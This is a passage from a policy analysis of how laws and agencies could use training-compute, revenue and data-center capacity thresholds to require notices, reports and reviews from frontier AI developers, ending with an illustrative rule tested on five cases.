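Suppose a startup has no revenue and spends $900 million in a year on AI research and development. It uses $700 million of this to rent about 160,000 H100s for three months. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it can complete

($700 million ÷ $140 million) × 10<sup>26</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

This is 50 times the compute threshold in Anthropic's framework, but the framework would not apply because the startup meets neither half of the size condition. The startup would have only the basic duties in California and New York, but it would have the full duties in the EU if it offered the model there. A rival that trained a model one-tenth as large but had $600 million of AI revenue would be subject to all of Anthropic's framework.

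CSIS reports that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that cost at least $100 million. The startup's model would have met both conditions. The later amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

A revenue condition can also take effect late. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $6 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. Anthropic's framework doesn't define spending, so a company that buys $2 billion of chips might count only $400 million a year by spreading the cost over five years in its accounts. At Colossus 2's average cost, $2 billion buys about 62,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model with more than 7 ×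 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within a year.

Legislators accept these gaps partly to protect small companies. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledges that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. Legislators also faced political pressure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes meant to address opposition to the bill.

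Supporters also think few companies will fall into the gap. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the revenue threshold. WIRED countered that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since a competitive model now requires billions of dollars. Some startups may raise enough money for such a model well before they reach the revenue threshold, and the revenue condition exempts them.

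A company-size condition makes sense for expensive duties, since a startup with 30 employees may struggle to pay for outside evaluators and publish a risk report twice a year. The condition makes much less sense for a notice, which a company that can spend $140 million on one training run could write in an afternoon. Compute alone should therefore trigger the notice, as it already triggers California's basic duties. A legislature can add a size condition to any duties that follow the notice.

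### How many models will cross the thresholds?

An agency needs to know how many notices to expect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 released models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval: 103 to 306), and 81 will have passed 10<sup>26</sup> (90 percent interval: 45 to 148).

The forecast begins with the total computing that companies use for AI. Kumar and Manning combined two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to serving users, experiments and other work.

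Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so about 90 percent of each year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of that year's largest. The largest model usually took 10 to 50 percent, and the forecast assumes a wider range of about 5 to 50 percent. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

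A simplified example shows how this produces a count. Suppose developers use 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year to train released models, and the largest model uses 20 percent of it, or 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Models at least a tenth the size of the largest, including the largest itself, use 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total. If they average 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> each, there are 12, and only the bigger ones exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. If the total grows tenfold and the shares stay the same, there are still 12 models at least a tenth the size of the largest, but all of them exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

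The forecast's intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning used the same years to set up the model. Their data covered only notable models, so the central estimates are probably somewhat low. On the other hand, the forecast includes models that developers might never offer in the EU or the United States, and some image and video models that the EU's rules may not cover.

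The forecast is hard to compare with current counts because the published counts disagree. Its medians for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 24 above 10<sup>26</sup>. CSIS, citing Epoch AI, gives only about 18 above the lower threshold and three above the higher one as of May 2026. Kumar and Manning, also citing Epoch AI, reported about 30 and two in April 2025. The number of models ever released above a threshold cannot fall, so the two counts must use different lists or different standards of evidence.

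The May 2026 count is almost certainly too low. It includes only three models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and none from Anthropic or Google. But Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and at $2 per chip-hour a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about 2 percent of that. The count probably misses models because developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs. Nobody can properly check whether the forecast is right without the kind of notice that a training-run trigger would provide.

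Even if the forecast is right, the number of notices would be manageable. The medians imply 34 new models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2028, or about three a month, and 48 above 10<sup>25</sup>. Runs that never lead to a release would add to these counts. A small office could read that many short notices, but it could not test every model thoroughly, so the growth matters much more for heavier duties than for notices.

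The EU already has this problem because full duties begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and the Commission can change it without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

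### A threshold relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds set relative to the largest model. A regulator might, for example, cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest model at the start of that period. Their median forecasts have 14 to 16 new models a year meeting this test from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals ranging from six to 35. The number stays steady because, as in the simplified example, all models grow together, so about as many remain close in size to the largest.

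A steady number of covered runs is convenient for an agency with a fixed staff. But if the danger depends on what a model can do, the model doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one. Suppose the largest model used 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that, 10<sup>26</sup>. Several rivals' next models will use between 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so all of them are covered. If one company then completes a run of 10<sup>28</sup>, the threshold rises to 10<sup>27</sup> at the next update, and any rival that has not yet begun training is no longer covered, even though its plans are the same.

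A relative threshold also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. Mandatory notices would give the agency that information, but anyone could then multiply the published threshold by ten and learn roughly how much computing the leading developer had used. The agency could make this estimate less precise by rounding the threshold, or by raising it in large steps at fixed dates.

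California's statute lists useful criteria for judging any such change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A fixed threshold does better on the first two, but neither kind is easy for outsiders to verify. The department can only recommend changes, because the legislature removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust who was subject to the law.

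Fixed and relative thresholds can work together. A fixed threshold would trigger the notice, so every run above it would be reported even if another company trained a larger model. The agency could then use the notices to set a relative threshold for work that takes a lot of staff time, such as testing.

### Is training compute the right measure?

Critics object that training compute is a poor guide to risk. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites Hooker's similar argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable.

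Belfield agrees that basing rules on capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover these only after training, or even after release. By then someone may have stolen the model or used it to cause harm. Developers can, however, estimate compute before training. Belfield adds that few companies can afford the largest training runs, and that complying would cost little compared with development. This reply depends on larger runs continuing to produce more capable models, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if large gains in efficiency broke the link between compute and capability.

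Belfield's reply is convincing for a notice, because the agency only has to decide whom to question, and a rough measure available early is more useful for that than an accurate one available late. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore small models. The EU lets the Commission designate such models individually, and Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A drafter could add either provision without changing the main threshold.

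#### Efficiency gains

Developers steadily learn to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. Anthropic's framework acknowledges this and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. These efficiency gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold over time, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it.

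By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, raising a threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would reduce the number of models above it at the end of 2028 from 81 to 27. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a model just below the new threshold would be as capable as one that takes almost 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today. An agency that raised the threshold only to reduce its workload could therefore exempt models more powerful than any it had examined. It should first have evidence that models of that ability cause little harm, and it has no strong reason to raise the threshold for notices at all.

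Developers can also stay below a threshold by building on existing models. Ansari lists techniques for this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of other models and expanding a trained model. California's definition partly addresses this by counting the original training run together with later changes, but it is unclear what happens when someone else did the original run. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and another adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total is now 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which seems to make it a frontier model. Yet a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, and neither company did. A notice rule should require the company making the later changes to count the original run if it knows or can reasonably estimate the run's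 size.

#### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and select the best. Ansari estimates that, with this extra compute, an ability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup>. Such a model would be far below every compute threshold in the table, and the training thresholds that Ansari reviews impose no duties on the compute used to run a model.

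This is the best argument against relying on a training-run trigger alone. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but can't govern what happens after training. Ansari also examines 20 tools for monitoring or controlling models in use, and 15 of them rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. None would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself.

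Reports on expansions partly fill the gap, because running a model also takes chips. If a company used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to produce answers, it would need the same 70 million H100-hours as a training run of that size. The agency would know from the company's basic notices that the capacity existed, but not how capable the model was with that much computing, so it might still have to ask about the most powerful uses.

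### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another objection is that the law should regulate companies, not individual models. Much of the risk depends on the company itself, including its security, its staff and how it uses its models internally. Auditors also check a company's revenue and research spending, while developers calculate their own training compute. And a company can do a lot of training without any single model passing a threshold. If it trained 12 models with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each, it would use more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in total, but no model would reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

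Existing laws partly do this. California requires large developers to have a company-wide safety framework and to consider risks from using their models internally. Michigan's bill goes further because it has no compute threshold. CSIS thinks the bill is meant to cover inexpensive models from companies that spend heavily overall, such as DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. The bill would cover all 12 models in the example and the startup with no revenue.

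But the $5 million minimum per model is low. At $2 per chip-hour it buys about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a large developer might have to treat many minor models as covered.

A more basic limitation of a company test is that it identifies companies that deserve attention but not when a particular run is about to begin. It also works badly for a newcomer, which may have no revenue, few staff and one very large run. Regulating the company is right for rules about how it manages its security or uses models internally, but the size of the run is a better trigger for advance notice.

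A modest addition could cover the 12 smaller models by requiring a developer to give notice when its total training compute for all models passes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within 12 months, even if no single model passes 10<sup>26</sup>. None of the laws and proposals in the table includes such a total. Developers would need guidance on which experiments to count, but most should be able to produce the figure because they already have to plan and pay for the computing.

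## Setting tiers and testing a draft rule on example expansions

A short notice is enough for most compute expansions, but a government may want details of the largest ones and may want a few projects to wait for a decision. It can set three rising thresholds, with the lowest requiring a notice, the next a detailed report, and the highest a review. The US government has drafted two schemes of this kind for chip exports. Neither operated, so they are useful as designs but give no evidence of how companies would respond.

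### Two tiered schemes for chip exports

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with several exceptions (summarized in Mondaq, 2025). Exports to 18 allies and partners, such as Japan and Germany, would have needed no license. Elsewhere, a recipient could generally get up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without one. Above that amount, BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its national cap, but refuse them for more sensitive countries.

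Large operators from the United States or certain allied countries could instead apply once for approval to build data centers almost anywhere outside arms-embargoed countries. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could install no more than 7 percent in any other single country. As with spending, a limit set as a share allows larger companies to build larger clusters. An operator with a million chips could put 70,000 of them in one such country, while an operator with 10 million could put 700,000 there.

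Approving a company once is still a sensible way to avoid reviewing each of its projects, as FERC does with blanket certificates for pipelines. But the approved companies would be the ones building the most, so approval should replace only the review, not the report. BIS abolished the operator program and the yearly exemption in November 2026, but part of the new rule still uses preapproval. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved companies.

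In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a replacement with tiers based on the size of the planned installation. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that exporters would have received fast approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. For medium-sized installations, they would have needed Commerce's permission before applying for a license, and the customer would have had to disclose how it used the equipment and let US inspectors in. If one organization planned to install 200,000 or more GB300s in one country, the two governments would probably have had to negotiate security assurances.

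The GB300 has about the same 16-bit speed as the B200. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 GB300s would need about three and a half years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 200,000 would need less than a week. The middle tier covered everything in between, so a site that needed three years would have had the same duties as one that needed a week. Tiers spaced about a factor of ten apart would separate such sites better.

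The draft would also have made operators in the top tier invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. Tom's Hardware points out that their costs would double if they had to match every dollar spent at home, as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates reportedly had to do for earlier licenses. Such a condition has nothing to do with whether a cluster is dangerous. Officials can use a review as leverage, so the law should list the grounds on which they can refuse a project or attach conditions to it. Commerce withdrew the draft in March 2026 without explanation, and a US official told Reuters that it had never passed an early stage.

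### Amodei's proposals for blocking and waiting

For AI compute, a drafter could require a notice for an increase of 10,000 H100-equivalents and a report for an increase of 100,000, which is almost exactly the cluster threshold in Biden's executive order. Running at 40 percent of peak performance, the smaller addition would need about 293 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the larger about 29. If a review is needed at all, it should cover the training run. A review of new capacity is harder to justify than a notice or report, because AI companies have no captive customers and the government can still intervene when someone uses the chips for something dangerous.

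Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed reviews of this kind for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and general pacing of the most advanced models. He opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

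Under the pacing element, an agency would set capability thresholds along with safety and security requirements. It could block a company from training or deploying a model too capable for the safeguards in place. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary hostile to the plan, Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing, and the agency could act even if the model posed no imminent risk. However, nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, so at that stage the agency would have to rely on the planned size of the run and on results from the developer's earlier models.

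The speed limit is a waiting period after training, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to develop later frontier models. The agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic itself is adopting a wait of only 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

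A fixed waiting period is simpler than a review because nobody has to decide anything, so an overworked agency can't prolong the delay. But it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. It would also be hard to enforce from outside, since the company runs the new model on its own chips. Officials would probably depend on evaluators inside the company to tell them how the model was being used.

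Neither measure depends on new capacity, so a company could become subject to both while using chips it has owned for years. California officials have recommended letting the state cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research, as Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The proposal is not yet law. To enforce it, the state would need to know how a company divides its chips among different uses, which a report on added capacity would not show.

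### Do such rules favor incumbents?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that compliance is a fixed cost that large laboratories can absorb but that doesn't work for the many small custom models businesses use. Sacks also objects to the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his October warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He puts the leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

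The strength of this argument depends on the threshold and the duty. Suppose testing, audits and outside evaluators cost a developer $5 million per model, and compute costs $2 per H100-hour.

| Training compute | Cost of the computing | Compliance cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $14 million | 36% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.36% |

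Sacks is right that heavy duties at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would favor large companies. His objection is much weaker against heavy duties that begin at 10<sup>27</sup>, and weaker still against a notice of a page or two. A size condition such as the one in Anthropic's June framework would also protect small developers, though it would exempt a well-funded startup with no revenue.

Counting training compute cumulatively creates a problem for custom models. If a company releases a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hospital that adapts it with a few hours of computing would count as having trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Thousands of organizations might then have to file, so a notice rule should exempt anyone who adds less than, say, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to an existing model. VandeHei and Allen note that smaller models carry risks of their own, especially when users can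 download and customize them, but requiring a notice from every such user would be a poor way to find the dangerous models.

Hot Air accuses Anthropic of having built or funded the only organizations able to do the outside evaluations, but offers little evidence. A law could still reduce the risk of conflicts of interest by barring anyone with financial ties to a developer, or to its competitors, from evaluating that developer's models.

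Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who believes AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under the plan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted would do none of what the essay describes. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case, so companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

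Because of this last criticism, the law should describe a review that ends without an objection only as permission to proceed, not as a finding that the model is safe. Amodei, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### Deadlines and silence

Governments have recently considered review periods of one to three months. The voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order gives the US government early access to models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). Thirty days is short for testing a finished model thoroughly, but it is probably enough to read the plan for a training run and decide whether it needs a closer look.

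A two-stage review would spare most developers the longer wait. The developer would file its plan 30 days before training and could start on day 31 if the agency did nothing. If the agency found one of the grounds listed in the law, it could order a full review of up to 60 more days. FERC uses much the same process for medium-sized pipeline projects.

Treating an agency's silence as permission protects companies from delay, but it also lets projects through when the agency is short of staff. The choice should depend on how easily the government can correct a mistake. It can let a new data center go ahead and still stop a dangerous use of it later. Mistakes involving a finished model are harder to correct because someone may steal a copy. Silence could count as permission for training runs too, if the agency can stop a run when new evidence justifies it. A legislature might reasonably treat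 silence as refusal for a run far larger than any before it.

An agency can avoid any deadline by repeatedly calling a filing incomplete. To prevent this, a rule could give the agency ten days to ask once for missing information and count its deadline from the company's answer.

Emergency powers also need a procedure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone. A person familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and no earlier warning of a security threat. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026)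 cites this as an example of control that is less transparent and less stable than a statute.

In a statement quoted in another Fortune article (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Under a compute rule, an emergency order could take effect at once but lapse after 14 days unless the agency published its reasons, or gave them to a court if they had to stay secret.

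### Confidentiality and penalties

Confidentiality can increase with each tier. An agency could publish basic notices after about six months, when satellite images will often show the site anyway. It would keep the contents of reports confidential, and only a few named officials could see plans for training runs, on a system separate from ordinary email.

Companies may respond by writing documents purely for the regulator. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says Anthropic produced one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually follows, and he doubts that lawmakers can specify a risk report that companies can't game. A compute report is harder to game because it consists mostly of quantities, such as chips, dates and planned FLOP, many of which the agency can check against supplier and utility records. For safety plans, the agency could ask for the internal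 document that the company's managers approved.

Fines need to be much larger than the $10,000 maximum in the 2024 BIS proposal. They could grow with the project's size and the length of the delay, as under H.R. 9183. At 0.1 percent of the project's cost per week, a company that filed ten weeks late on a $9.2 billion phase would owe $92 million. Fines for honest errors in estimating a run's size should be much smaller.

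A fine may not stop a developer from starting a run before its waiting period ends. Parekh reports that Amodei said six weeks is a long time in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a head start could be worth more than any likely fine, the agency also needs the power to halt the run.

### Who may change the numbers

A threshold can go out of date even when an agency has the power to change it, as the EU's training threshold shows. A rule should therefore require the agency to reconsider each number every year and to publish its reasons even when it changes nothing.

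The legislature could let the agency adjust the thresholds for capacity and money by up to a factor of two each year, after 60 days of public comment. For training runs, the agency could lower the notice threshold on its own but would need the legislature's consent to raise it. An unnecessary notice takes up a few hours of a developer's time, whereas the agency may never learn about a run that falls below a higher threshold.

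Changes also need a transition period. Under the November 2026 export rule, shipments already on their way could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days, as WilmerHale explains. Similarly, if a training threshold fell during a run, the developer could continue but would have to give notice within 30 days.

States might lose the power to set their own thresholds. AI Central describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would stop states from specifically regulating AI development for three years. The draft would probably block a state from using training runs to trigger reporting, though a requirement to report data center capacity might survive. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

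### An illustrative rule

The rule below combines these choices with the tests for cost, capacity and training compute. It is an illustration, not existing law or a bill, and all its numbers are examples.

1. A company must give notice by the next quarterly filing date after it makes a binding commitment to add 10,000 H100-equivalents or more at a site, or to spend $1 billion or more on AI computing capacity. The notice gives the site, the approximate size, and the companies that own, operate and use the capacity.
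2. If the addition is 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, the company must report its cost, timetable, chips, tenants and lenders within 60 days. It must also report any existing chips that have had no work for more than a month.
3. Rented capacity counts toward the total of the company that rents it. Additions within 36 months count together. So do sites under common control, unless the company shows that they cannot run one job.
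4. A replacement that adds no computing power is exempt. For an addition below the limits in clause 1, the company files only a short notice within 30 days of switching on the chips, and only if the site then has at least 10,000 H100-equivalents.
5. A developer must give notice 30 days before starting any training that it expects to bring a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total, whoever owns the chips. If it learns this only after training has begun, it has 14 days to give notice. Anyone who adds less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to an existing model is exempt from this clause, but no other exemption affects it.
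6. If the expected total is above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the developer must include its training and safety plans. Within 30 days, the agency may order a review of up to 60 more days on grounds listed in the law. If it does not, the developer may proceed. No model may pass 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before these periods end.

### Five cases

The cases use the same power and efficiency assumptions as the earlier conversions. Costs are based on Colossus 2's average of $32,200 per H100-equivalent, except in the chip replacement case, where the building already exists.

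In the repair, an operator replaces about 3,600 failed H100s in a 5-megawatt hall with the same model. The 40-megawatt hall is new and contains 20,000 B200s for serving users. At the 100-megawatt site, 50,000 B200s replace about 71,400 H100s. The 1-gigawatt campus has four phases, each owned by a separate company and containing 125,000 B200s. In the last case, a developer does an 88-day run of about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on a million H100-equivalents that it already owns.

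| Case | Capital outlay | Scale | Duplication | Training-run trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW repair | At most $115 million, below the limit | No net increase | None, because the old chips have failed | No | None |
| 40 MW hall for users | About $1.5 billion, notice | 45,500 H100-equivalents, notice | None if existing sites are full | No, unless its use changes | Notice |
| Chip replacement at 100 MW | Around $2 billion, notice | Net increase of 42,000, notice | Depends on what happens to the old chips | No | Notice |
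| 1 GW campus in four phases | About $9.2 billion per phase, notice | 284,000 per phase, report | Unclear without knowing each company's spare capacity | No, until training is planned | Notice and report for each phase |
| Record run on existing chips | No new spending | No increase | None, because the chips are in use | Yes, above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Notice, plans and possible review |

The duplication test does not change the duty in any of the five cases. To apply it to the campus, officials would need to investigate four companies' spare capacity, and they would want the reports whatever they found.

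A power threshold of 50 megawatts, as in H.R. 9183, would not cover the hall meant for serving users. A notice is still worthwhile, even though the planned use is harmless, because if the operator switched the hall to training, a run there could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 64 days. The developer would have to give a separate notice before any such training began.

The chip replacement would not trigger a power test either, because the site still draws 100 megawatts. The net increase applies only if the old H100s leave service. If the company moved all of them to another building, its total capacity would rise by about 114,000 H100-equivalents. The second building would need its own notice, and the company would have to file a report if the two sites were counted together.

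Dividing the campus among four companies makes little difference, since each phase is far above both capacity thresholds. The builders would need to divide it among 12 companies to avoid reports and among 114 to avoid notices based on capacity. But separate filings could hide that one developer rents all four phases. Under Clause 3, that developer would have to report all 1.14 million H100-equivalents. If the phases could work on one job, the campus would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 26 days, compared with 103 days for a single phase.

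The record run would cost more than $4 billion at the assumed rental price, but it triggers none of the tests for expansions because the developer already has the chips. Only clauses 5 and 6 cover it.

### Checking a draft before adopting it

Before adopting a rule, a drafter should apply it to the largest known data centers and training runs and see which ones it misses. The illustrative rule covers only additions, so it would miss Colossus 2 and New Carlisle until their owners expanded them or changed their chips. It needs another clause requiring a single report on every existing site above 100,000 H100-equivalents. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would fall below the notice threshold, although it is above the EU's threshold. The rule would cover Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 if their developers trained them today.

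The drafter should then repeat the exercise after rearranging the same projects on paper. The company could lease its chips instead of buying them, give each phase to a different subsidiary, or put half the capacity in another country. If a large project no longer has to be reported after such a change, the definitions of control, rental and linked sites probably need revising.

The number of filings is harder to estimate, but a drafter can calculate an upper limit. Suppose companies add 10 million H100-equivalents a year, about nine times the capacity of Colossus 2 in June 2026. They could make at most 1,000 separate additions of 10,000 or more, and at most 100 of 100,000 or more. If officials spent one day on each notice and ten more on each report, the work would take at most about 1,100 working days a year, or five full-time staff. The short notices for smaller additions and for expensive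 projects that add little capacity would add to this work. Training runs would add roughly three notices a month in 2028 if Kumar and Manning's forecast is right.

Both results can change a lot in two years. If yearly additions grew 4.1-fold a year, Kumar and Manning's median growth rate for AI computing, the ceiling would rise from 1,000 notices to about 17,000. If computing became 30 percent cheaper each year, the $1 billion limit would allow a cluster of about 63,000 H100-equivalents instead of 31,000. The agency would probably need to raise the capacity threshold and lower the spending threshold at the same time.

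Training runs need different treatment. If the largest runs kept doubling in size every six months, the record would rise from the run in the example to almost 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in two years. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would then be about 2 percent of the record, and many more developers would have to wait for a possible review. The agency could raise the review threshold if earlier reviews showed that models of that size caused little harm. It should keep the notice threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, particularly if it has raised the capacity threshold. With a capacity threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a company could add just under that amount without advance notice and complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month.
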